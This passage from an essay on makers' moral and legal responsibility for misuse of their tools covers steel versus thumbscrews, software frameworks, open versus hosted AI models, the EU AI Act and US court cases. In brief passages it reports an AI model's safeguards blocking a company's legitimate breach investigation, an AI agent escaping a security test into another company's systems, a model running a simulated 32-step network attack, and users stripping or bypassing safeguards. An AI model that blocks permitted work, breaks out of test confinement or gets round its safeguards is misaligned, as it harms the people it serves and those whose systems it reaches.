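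### Looking early and looking late

A further objection to Jonas comes from what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Jonas wanted people to look furthest ahead when they know least about the effects. If they held back every time they lacked this knowledge, they would start almost nothing and never learn what the effects were.

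Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which makers can often do. The toolmaker might sell a few hundred trackers before she sells 100,000, and design them so that a software update can make the warning chirp louder. ArduPilot's developers were less able to correct mistakes, because they could not take back code that other people had already copied. The fewer chances a maker will have to correct a mistake, the more she should find out before release. Anders similarly said that nuclear tests were no longer experiments once their effects had left the laboratory.

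### A working standard

Before releasing something, a maker can reasonably ask herself:

- What will people with ordinary failings do with it?
- What will happen if it works as planned, and what if it goes wrong?
- What is the worst use that someone could realistically make of it, and how likely is that?
- Could I still change it or withdraw it after the first bad reports?

The answer to the last question should determine how much work she puts into the others. She should also consult people besides her colleagues, preferably someone who gains nothing from the release and someone who knows the people it might hurt. The staff of a women's refuge could probably have told the toolmaker in an afternoon how violent men find their former wives. For large programmes planned well in advance, Douglas recommends general public discussion.

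Ignorance does not excuse a maker if a competent colleague would have known, if she avoided finding out, or if someone had told her. If she realises that she cannot tell what a release will do, that grave harm is a realistic possibility, and that she could not undo it, she knows she is imposing a risk, even if she does not know its size. Going ahead without a strong reason or further checks is then reckless rather than negligent.

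Ignorance remains a good excuse for harms that an honest and well-advised search would have missed, although the maker may still have to pay for the damage. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which Mitcham discusses, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine through old shafts. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable without any finding that he had been careless.

Being unable to foresee the details of a harm does not excuse a maker who could have foreseen that kind of harm. Jason Short could not have predicted wooden cabins on Russian trucks, but it would have been enough to foresee that someone would turn the aircraft into weapons, a use the developers had already pledged not to support.

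## Whether a general-purpose tool lowers its maker's responsibility

Makers of general-purpose products have another excuse, that they didn't make the product for any particular use. Most people would say that a steelmaker is less responsible for torture than someone who makes thumbscrews, the small clamps torturers once used to crush fingers, even if her steel is used in the same dungeon. That seems right for three different reasons, and one can apply to a product without the others.

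### Why steel seems different from thumbscrews

A steelmaker who sells thousands of tonnes to hundreds of firms cannot know which bar will be made into an instrument of torture, and her ignorance excuses her. She loses that excuse once a customer tells her he plans to make one, even though steel has as many uses as before. The same is true of a toolmaker who sells trackers in shops.

The good uses of steel far outweigh the bad ones. (American copyright law also gives makers some credit for lawful uses, under the Sony rule.) These benefits are a reason to sell steel, but they do not justify every way of selling a versatile product. Suppose a product does 1,000 units of good and 100 units of harm, and a safeguard would reduce the good by 5 units and the harm by 60. Selling the product without the safeguard does 900 units of good on balance, and selling it with the safeguard does 955, so the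 900 does not justify leaving the safeguard out.

Finally, the design of a steel bar does not favour crushing fingers over holding up a bridge, whereas the thumbscrew's maker shaped it to cause pain. But a harmful design does not always make its maker blameworthy. A craftsman who makes a working replica of a thumbscrew for a museum has probably done nothing wrong, even though it is well suited to torture.

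The steelmaker's case seems so easy because all three reasons normally apply to her, while often only one or two apply to software makers.

### Whether technology can be neutral

The point about design is part of an older dispute over whether technology is morally neutral, so that only its uses are good or bad. Joseph Pitt (2014) is one of the few philosophers to defend neutrality at length, in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and argues that objects do not endorse anything. He puts more effort into a fallback argument that, even if artifacts could contain values, saying so would add nothing, because so many people take part in designing, approving, producing and marketing them. He thinks the slogan about guns offers a false choice, since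 people rarely kill without using something, but he concludes that "the culprit is people".

The most famous counterexample comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. He argued in 1980 that the New York city builder Robert Moses had made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses to keep black people, few of whom could afford cars, away from the beaches. If he was right, the bridges went on excluding people without anyone making a further decision. Pitt asks how anyone could tell Moses's values from those of everybody else involved in the road. Later writers have also disputed Moses's motive and whether the bridges actually blocked buses. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that the example does not have to be true, because a possible case is enough to refute the claim that artifacts cannot embody values.

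Heyndels also rejects Pitt's definition of a value. He argues that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, not their endorsement of it. Historians can find out what an object was for, and therefore which values its makers were serving, although the dispute over Moses shows how difficult this can be.

In *Materializing Morality* (2006), Peter-Paul Verbeek examines how products affect their users' behaviour. He borrows the idea of a "script" from Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who held that a product's design encourages some actions and discourages others. Drivers slow down at a speed bump to protect their shock absorbers, and people throw plastic cups away because the cups would not survive much washing. A man who wants revenge may kill if he has a gun in his hand. Verbeek concludes that designers influence how people act whether they mean to or not, and that they should try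 to anticipate this influence. But he accepts that they cannot fully predict it, noting that the telephone and the typewriter began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing or blind.

The most useful test for makers comes from *Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014). An artifact embodies a value if its designed features can help to achieve that value and the designers included them for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to safety standards and its function is to protect people from floods. A knife is for cutting, which may help to feed someone or to kill him. A museum can use a hygrometer, which measures humidity, to protect its paintings, but that is not the hygrometer's function. If a racetrack owner installed a speed bump to make races more exciting, it would still be a device for road safety.

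Kroes and van de Poel's account fits the intuition about steel well because it allows thumbscrews to be bad in themselves while steel is neutral. But makers can be responsible whether or not their tools are neutral. If Pitt is right that people are always the culprits, those people include designers. Selling steel to a known torturer is wrong even if steel is neutral. A design can also make a harm more likely without anyone intending it. Heyndels mentions a Hewlett-Packard camera that, in 2009, followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. He warns that developers can use the claim of neutrality to evade responsibility, and adds that they are sometimes culpable for not knowing about such effects.

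He also accepts that an artifact's value can change if most people come to use it for something morally different from what its designers intended. A maker therefore cannot fix that value permanently at the design stage.

### Five features of software

*On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) offers software makers a way to decide which of their products are general-purpose in the way steel is. It starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's model of outcomes that many people produce together through actions that are morally neutral on their own.

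In Floridi's model, people in a network act on inputs, meaning decisions already made and things that already exist, and their actions combine to produce a result. To assign responsibility, an analyst works backwards from the result to everyone whose actions contributed to it, whatever they intended. The analyst stops before the inputs, so the people who produced them get no share of the responsibility. Wolf and colleagues call this the fixed-history model.

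They add a chained-history model, which joins two such networks end to end. The first network produces a piece of software, the second uses it to produce something else, and responsibility can pass back from the second to the first. In one of their cases, Facebook's developers built an interface that let other companies collect data about its users, and Cambridge Analytica misused the interface to influence people in an election. The analysis ends with Cambridge Analytica if the interface counts as a fixed input, but chaining the two histories makes Facebook's developers and managers candidates for a share of the responsibility too. The model does not determine how large their share is.

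Five features of the software help to decide which model to use:

| If the software... | use this model |
|---|---|
| is closer to the hardware | Fixed history |
| is riskier | Chained history |
| handles more sensitive data | Chained history |
| has users whom its developer controls or knows better | Fixed history |
| is more general-purpose | Fixed history |
| is more special-purpose | Chained history |

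Wolf and colleagues explain closeness to the hardware by comparing it to selling paint. The supplier deserves neither praise when a customer paints a "Welcome Home" sign nor blame when another paints a racist threat with the same kind of brush. That would change if one spray paint turned out to be especially good for large-scale graffiti and its manufacturer did nothing to discourage that use. For risk, they compare lumber with materials for nuclear weapons. They also think software is riskier when its task has no guaranteed right answer. Sorting a list has one, but assigning new students to rooms requires someone to decide whose preferences count most.

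They do not intend the features as a checklist. None of them automatically takes priority, and other people may add more.

### A page handler, face recognition and an AI model

Wolf and colleagues discuss face recognition software and page handlers, the parts of operating systems that move blocks of data in and out of memory. Their method also extends to general-purpose AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mozilla also credited it with 271 of the fixes in a single release of the Firefox browser.

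| Feature | Page handler | Face recognition | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from hardware | Close | Far | Far |
| Risk | Low | High | High |
| Data | All kinds, handled alike | Sensitive | Whatever users supply, often sensitive |
| Control over users | Almost none | High if the seller picks its customers | High if hosted, almost none if released |
| Purpose | General | Special | Very general |

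The page handler is the general-purpose tool in this group, comparable to steel. Medical records pass through it along with all other data, and it normally can't distinguish between them. Wolf and colleagues therefore think its closeness to the hardware outweighs the sensitivity of the data. But they add that the chained model might suit a page handler better if a programmer wrote it to examine the data and treat sensitive pages differently.

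Face recognition fits the chained model. Its maker may not know whether a customer will use it to sort holiday photographs or to look for terrorists at a border, where a mistake matters much more. But every use attaches an identity to a face, so every use puts privacy at risk. Amazon's employees could therefore object in 2018 to selling such software to the police without knowing which officer would misuse it.

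The AI model's generality favours the fixed model, but its risk, its data and its distance from the hardware favour the chained one. Wolf and colleagues don't weight these features, and counting how many favour each side would be arbitrary. It is better to ask whether the three reasons for protecting the steelmaker also apply to the AI developer.

Not knowing the particular uses of her model does little to reduce a developer's responsibility. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on how people abuse their models, and Happe and colleagues find the same kinds of abuse across these reports, including malicious software, phishing and covert political influence. Like the seller of 100,000 trackers, a developer knows that some users will abuse her product. The good uses, such as repairing Firefox, are a strong reason to make the model available to at least some people, but they do not excuse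 her for omitting a safeguard that would leave most of those uses intact.

AI differs from steel most in its design. Nobody can make steel that works in a bridge but fails in a thumbscrew, whereas an AI developer can train a model, however imperfectly, to refuse some requests and answer others. This makes her more like the programmer whose page handler examines the data. Generality therefore excuses her much less than it excuses a steelmaker, and the AI engineers who thought their components were too general for ethical scrutiny relied on it too heavily.

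### Control that the maker does not use

In one row of their table, Wolf and colleagues say that a developer who has more control over her users, or knows more about them, in some cases has less responsibility for what they do, which seems backwards. Their example is a professor who writes software to show a class of security professionals how a recent attack worked. The fixed model applies if she takes care to keep the software within the class, and the chained model applies if she posts it on an open website.

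The careful professor is less responsible because she used her control. But if she later hears that a student is breaking into a bank with the program, and she could disable his copy but does not bother, her control makes her more responsible for the break-in. Knowledge also increases responsibility, which is why the knowing sale of the tracker was worse than the public one.

Wolf and colleagues come close to saying this. They argue that Facebook should have known a good deal about Cambridge Analytica before giving it tools for collecting sensitive data, and they accept that some software may be too dangerous to show to any class. Their rule needs a small correction. Having control increases a maker's forward-looking responsibility, because she can do more to prevent harm. She can then be blamed for less later if she uses that control well, and for more if she leaves it unused.

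### Hosted models and released weights

An AI developer's control over her model depends largely on how she releases it. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. If she hosts the model, the weights stay on computers she controls, and customers send their requests over the internet. She can log and block requests, close accounts, and change the safeguards when she discovers a new kind of abuse. If she releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and she has none of these controls over their copies. Released models often come with safeguards too, but users can remove them.

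A hosted provider therefore resembles a toolmaker who rents out trackers and can see where each one goes. It cannot claim to have no control over how its product is used, but it can sometimes truthfully say that it tried to prevent misuse and failed, since providers' own abuse reports show that people get around their protections.

A developer who releases a model's weights has no control over users, but she gave up that control herself. As with ArduPilot's code, she cannot take the copies back, so most of her responsibility lies in the decision to release them. Before she does, she should ask what people could do with the model once they have removed its safeguards, because some users will remove them.

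Hosting may still be the wrong choice for some models, because the provider decides who may use a hosted model and may decide badly or unfairly. Happe and colleagues describe what happened after an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with an Anthropic model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Happe and colleagues also worry that few countries control the hosted models, since most providers are American or Chinese. Releasing a weak model that helps many defenders may be reasonable, but it is harder to justify releasing one that can attack a network without expert help. Hardware costs used to limit this danger because the models people could afford to run themselves were too weak, but recent research suggests that small models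 are catching up.

People who build tools around other companies' models have a different problem, because users can replace the model. Happe and colleagues imagine a program for testing computer security whose maker has given it the best available safeguards. A user later replaces the model inside it with a more capable one, which gets past the safeguards. They think it would be unfair to blame the toolmaker for something she could not reasonably have foreseen. That seems right for the first such case. But anyone building such a tool now knows that models improve quickly and that users swap them, so she should at least expect her safeguards to weaken.

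### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats generality in almost the opposite way from Wolf and colleagues' table. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's most demanding duties to prevent misuse fall on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They think these providers arguably have far more power over misuse than the businesses that deploy the models, because providers decide when to release a capability, who gets it and what security comes with it.

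The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on those models enough information to understand what they can and cannot do. Some models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, broadly because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and protect them against theft. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from the models' development, sale or use.

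A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and a provider that follows it gets a presumption that it is complying with the Act. The code names four risks that every such provider must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must consider how malicious people might exploit the model once it is part of a larger system, and must restrict or withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues think the usual safeguards work best against a single harmful request and are much less effective when an AI agent does harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent.

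The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The explicit duty to assess such misuse applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for use in courts or schools, rather than to providers of models as such. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

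Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a provider cannot escape those duties just by stating in its terms of service that its general-purpose system is not for high-risk uses, if its other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. But the June amendments give written exclusions some effect. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help that company with documents and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

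## Where courts draw the line for makers of dual-use tools

Much of the law on makers' responsibility comes from judges deciding, after some harm, whether a particular company should pay for it, unlike the AI Act's duties, which legislators wrote in advance. When someone else did the harm, the company's liability is secondary, meaning it arises from helping or inducing that person's wrongdoing. Since 1984, the US Supreme Court has decided five important secondary liability cases, three of them about copyright infringement and the other two about killings.

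### Video recorders and file sharing

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax home video recorder to copy the studios' broadcasts. According to law professor Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony. Then Justice O'Connor changed her mind, and Sony won 5–4 in January 1984.

The majority borrowed a rule from patent law that protects people who sell ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses. The recorder had such a use, because people taped programmes to watch later. The big sports leagues did not object, and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that he was glad families could tape his programme. The majority held that such taping was fair even without permission. The rule only requires that a product be capable of substantial lawful use, so a seller could win even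 if most buyers broke the law. The majority wanted to protect copyright without letting its owners control unrelated trades, as a film studio could if it had a veto over video recorders.

In 2001, a federal appeals court held that Napster, a file-sharing service, was probably liable because it kept a central index of its users' music files and could have searched it for pirated recordings and shut out the people sharing them. Grokster and StreamCast then released programs that worked without a central index. Neither company could see or stop a particular copy, and both argued that the Sony rule protected them because people could also use the programs legally, for example to share Shakespeare's plays.

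The Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The opinion mentions a statistician's finding that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted, but the justices relied mainly on what the companies had said and done. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking Napster's users how they would get around its new fees or a court-ordered shutdown. Its chief technology officer said that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would get the company into the news. Both companies answered users' questions about playing copyrighted films, and neither tried to filter anything. StreamCast also blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network for piracy.

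The Court held that anyone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting its use for infringement, and shows that aim by words or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that results. According to the headnotes in the Supreme Court Reporter, knowing about the infringement or providing ordinary technical support or updates would not have been enough. A company that released the same program without mentioning Napster might therefore have won, even though its users would have copied just as much music.

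### Social media and guns

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law against knowingly giving substantial help to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that ISIS had recruited and raised money on the companies' platforms for years, and that the companies knew it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, even if true, did not amount to aiding the attack.

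According to the official summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) on Justia, a person aids and abets a wrong only by consciously and culpably taking part in it to help it succeed. The less help someone gave, the more knowing and culpable they must have been for a court to hold them liable. The social media companies, which were sued over an ISIS attack, had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman used their platforms to plan the attack. At worst, the companies had failed to remove ISIS's accounts, and the justices found no duty to do so. The justices contrasted the case with *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglary business was liable for a murder he committed during a burglary.

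The justices were less convincing about the companies' recommendation algorithms, which showed ISIS material to the people most likely to be interested in it. The justices treated the algorithms as mere infrastructure because they handled all content alike. But the companies chose to build systems that influence what people watch, so calling the companies passive seems hard to justify.

The Court applied the same reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 permits a year, yet its government says that up to 90 per cent of the guns recovered at crime scenes there came from the United States. It sued seven American manufacturers for carelessly letting their guns reach traffickers. A 2005 law bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had broken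 the law themselves. It alleged that they had aided dealers' illegal sales.

Mexico alleged that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew to be crooked, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to attract the drug cartels, including a Colt pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. The Court unanimously rejected all three arguments. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had neither named the crooked dealers nor given reason to think that the manufacturers could identify them. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* puts the number of dealers near the border at 6,700. The justices saw the lack of controls as a failure to act, and pointed out that law-abiding customers might like the same guns as the cartels.

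Justice Kagan's opinion contrasts the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose criminal conviction the Court upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or about 300 times as much of the drug. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors. The size of the orders was good evidence that the pharmacy knew he was distributing the drug illegally, and the discounts showed that it wanted him to distribute more.

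### Knowing who the wrongdoer is

The toolmaker who knowingly sold the tracker differed from the gun makers because she knew exactly which customer meant to do harm. Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, came closer to her position. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and said this ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

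All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (March 2026). Seven of them held that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. They rejected the appeals court's view that a provider is liable if it supplies a service knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies, among others, liable for what users do.

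Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but rejected the rule. She pointed out that a provider could now sell a connection, without being liable, to a man who says a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. Under the ordinary law of civil wrongs, she wrote, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may count as intending to help even without wanting anyone shot. Sotomayor would have excused Cox because the notices identified connections rather than people, and the person copying music might be anyone in the house or a neighbour with the wifi password.

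The majority's rule would clear the toolmaker in the knowing sale if it applied, but it covers copyright infringement, not beatings. Sotomayor's account is probably closer to the law that would apply to her. In the gun case, though, Kagan doubted that selling to known lawbreakers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough for liability on its own. The toolmaker did more than that in the adapted sale, where she removed the speaker to help one man avoid detection.

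### The Tornado Cash prosecution

In 2023, US prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, with crimes that could send him to prison. The program pools people's cryptocurrency and pays it out again so that outsiders cannot easily trace who sent what to whom. Some people use it for privacy and others to launder stolen money. Prosecutors alleged that criminals had laundered more than $1 billion through it, including hundreds of millions for a North Korean hacking group.

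Storm's lawyers argued that he had written a tool and could not control its users. By 2020 the founders had given up the ability to change the core program, so they could not have stopped a thief from using it. Prosecutors answered that the founders still ran the website most people used to reach the program, profited from it, and could have added checks there.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or to evade sanctions. The conviction rested on the argument that he knew the business was moving the proceeds of crime, since prosecutors had dropped the claim that he had failed to register it. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors could seek a new trial on the other two charges.

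### Foreseeable misuse

In product liability cases, courts instead ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must design for collisions because they can foresee that some drivers will crash, even though cars are not made for that purpose. Under the usual American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

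In *Hughes v. Apple*, people whose stalkers had followed them with AirTags, Apple's small location trackers, sued the company for inadequate safeguards. Apple replied that it should not have to answer for criminal misuse. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed most of the claims but let three plaintiffs go ahead with claims of negligence and defective design, which did not require them to show that Apple wanted to help stalkers. The judge noted that Apple might still turn out to have done all the law required.

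The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems and programs that run on remote servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many volunteers, such as those who work on ArduPilot. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as what a child might do with it.

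Deliberate crime fits that description poorly. But if a product is defective, a criminal's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a hacker injures someone through a security hole that a company left in its software, the company may have to compensate the victim. It can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates, or from a lack of safety updates, if these are within its control. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover a loss of privacy by itself, so it would do little for someone the police wrongly tracked with face recognition.

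### What increases a maker's liability

| What the maker knows or does | Liability for helping another person's wrong (US) | Liability for a defective product |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that some users will do harm | Not enough | Calls for reasonable precautions |
| Knows which user will do harm | Not enough in copyright since *Cox*; sometimes enough elsewhere | Can help to show carelessness |
| Keeps control over use | Enough in copyright if the maker also profits directly from the wrong | In the EU, can extend liability to updates |
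| Chooses a risky design | Enough in copyright if the product has no substantial lawful use; otherwise only evidence of intent | The central question |
| Promotes the wrong | Enough if the wrong follows | Can show that the misuse was foreseeable |

Promotion counts for most because it is the best evidence that the maker shared the user's purpose. Here the courts agree with the philosophers who think a shared purpose makes complicity worse. The idea is also old in copyright law. In 1911 the Supreme Court held the Kalem Company liable when theatres showed its unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*, because the company had advertised the film for that use. The Court noted that a liquor merchant would not be an accomplice merely for knowing that a buyer planned to use the liquor illegally.

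Control works less well as a basis for liability. American copyright law also holds someone vicariously liable if they profit directly from an infringement and fail to use a right to stop it. Courts have applied this rule to the owners of music venues. The appeals court cleared Cox on this point because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. But punishing companies for control they don't use gives them a reason to avoid having it. Grokster and StreamCast built their programs without the index that had exposed Napster to liability. An AI developer could similarly reduce one kind of legal risk by releasing a model's weights.

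A company may also be tempted to avoid finding out who is misusing its product. The Supreme Court partly addressed this problem in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that Ochoa discusses. It held that a company can be liable for inducing infringement if it believes wrongdoing is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

### Claims against AI developers

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why these factors are difficult to apply to AI. A developer knows her model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and users may not know those weaknesses. Smaller companies often adapt the model for a particular purpose before it reaches users, and no party has all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and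 ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user, such as a bank, primarily responsible.

The plaintiffs now suing AI developers mostly avoid relying on secondary liability by suing over the company's own conduct. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

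If the states can prove that OpenAI misled customers about safety, they do not have to show that it wanted anyone to be hurt. The complaints about suicide also differ from an ordinary case of misuse, because the injured person is the user, and a child or someone who is delusional may not be choosing freely. Chatbot makers might reply that they provide a service or express ideas rather than sell a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a teenager who died by suicide pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but only over the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the app was defective.

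Congress is considering a more direct approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clause seems to suit cases like the OpenAI agent that escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, because no human user chose that break-in and the developer cannot blame one. It is less clear how the clause would apply to a user who orders an attack, since the model would then be doing what the user intended. The draft has one Republican backer and is not law.

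### Where the law is a poor guide to morality

Judges in these cases sometimes said outright that they were not clearing the maker of moral blame. Kagan wrote that failures to act rarely count as aiding and abetting "even if in some sense blameworthy", and that responsible gun makers might well put limits on their dealers.

Courts sometimes find a company not liable for reasons that have little to do with how well it behaved. In the Grokster case, the justices described copyright law as a trade-off between protecting artists and encouraging new technology. That trade-off is a good reason not to make every manufacturer of recorders pay for piracy, but it does not excuse a manufacturer that ignores a cheap safeguard. The gun makers won with the help of a law that Congress passed to protect their industry, and that protection is not evidence that they were careful.

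A court also needs more evidence to hold a manufacturer liable than the manufacturer needs to start making inquiries. Mexico lost partly because it could not identify the crooked dealers, but a manufacturer can start by asking its distributors who they are. The EU directive narrows this gap by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if they refuse. The required state of mind differs too. Recklessness and negligence are ordinary grounds for moral blame, but in *Global-Tech* the Supreme Court said that neither was enough for inducing patent infringement.

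Courts' remedies also match moral blame only roughly. In the Twitter case, the justices worried that the family's argument would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world. A person can think a company deserves a little blame for leaving terrorists' accounts open without thinking it should pay for all those deaths. Conversely, a manufacturer that took every reasonable care, as the mill owner did in *Rylands v Fletcher*, may still have to pay for a defect.

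Sotomayor warned that Cox is now free to stop responding to infringement notices. If it stopped, the record companies would have little chance of winning a case against it. But Cox would be giving up a measure that, by its own account, had stopped nearly all the copying it heard about.

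## Whether a professional role excuses indifference to outcomes

The US Supreme Court cleared Twitter partly because it found that the company had no duty to remove ISIS's accounts. Engineers often argue similarly that they owe their employer or client good work, and that what people do with it afterwards is someone else's responsibility. This is the third premise of the handover defence, that the maker's role ends at delivery. It relies on role morality, the view that a social or professional role changes what morality requires or allows its holder to do.

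### The lawyer's secret

Defence lawyers are the usual example. Andrew Wilson told his lawyers, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, that he had murdered a corrections officer. Another man, Alton Logan, received a life sentence for that murder, and Coventry and Kunz did nothing to help him until Wilson died, 26 years later. If Wilson had confessed to a neighbour, almost everyone would condemn the neighbour for keeping quiet. Yet according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching programme at the University of Texas, lawyers who act as these two did are generally justified.

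The justification comes from the adversary system. Each side in a criminal trial has an advocate who argues for that side alone, and a judge or jury decides between them. Finding the real murderer is the job of the police and prosecutors. A defendant faces the power of the state, and his lawyer cannot defend him properly unless he can talk to her freely. She also learns his secrets only because she has promised to keep them. If Wilson had expected his lawyers to report him, he would hardly have confessed, and Logan would have been in prison just the same.

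Ethics Unwrapped discusses *Canceling Lawyers* (2024), a book by the legal ethicist Bradley Wendel. Wendel strongly supports lawyers who represent terrible clients, but he thinks they owe critics a better answer than that this is what lawyers do. Few of them take a client against their will. He expects them to explain what good their work does, to feel regret when it hurts people, and perhaps to accept blame from those people. So a lawyer's role does not excuse indifference to Logan, even if it excuses her silence.

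### Bridgman's free scientist

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, defended a similar freedom for scientists. In a 1947 essay that Douglas quotes, he wrote that understanding nature takes everything people have, so they cannot accept any handicaps, and he called artificial limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter "unthinkable". He was blunter about the atomic bomb, telling *Time* magazine: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

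Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, explains the reasoning behind these remarks. Bridgman was rejecting the specific demand that scientists make sure society uses their discoveries well. Such a duty would give society the right to insist on it and to punish scientists who failed. Bridgman thought this came too close to the Marxist slogan "from each according to his ability". Scientists may be unusually able to control their discoveries, but that does not give other people a claim on their labour. Politicians can already decide what research to fund and which industries to regulate.

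Jalloh also compares science to chess. A player might choose a weaker move to teach her opponent something. That could make her a good teacher, but teaching is not a reason that counts in chess. In the same way, a scientist should accept a theory because it agrees with the facts, whatever its effects on society. She can still act on moral concerns as a citizen.

Bridgman himself cared about outcomes. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure, which helped in designing bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946 he wrote to Hans Bethe about the coming nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, because he feared that scientists had not done all they could to rule out an explosion of the ocean itself. He said he worried most that the public might find out about the gamble and suppress science. The explosion itself worried him less, because it would not much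 trouble "a world of dead men". In 1957 he wrote in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* that it is "up to us" whether people use technology for good or harm.

The chess comparison is fair for judging whether a theory is true, but it is much less help in deciding what to investigate, build or publish, because those acts affect other people. Nothing in chess gives a player who smells smoke a reason to leave the board, but she should leave. Bridgman was also right that a duty to guarantee good uses would be too heavy, since nobody could fulfil it. The duty to avoid recklessness and negligence is smaller, because it requires a scientist only to take care over what she has already chosen to do.

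### Florman and the public's choice of ends

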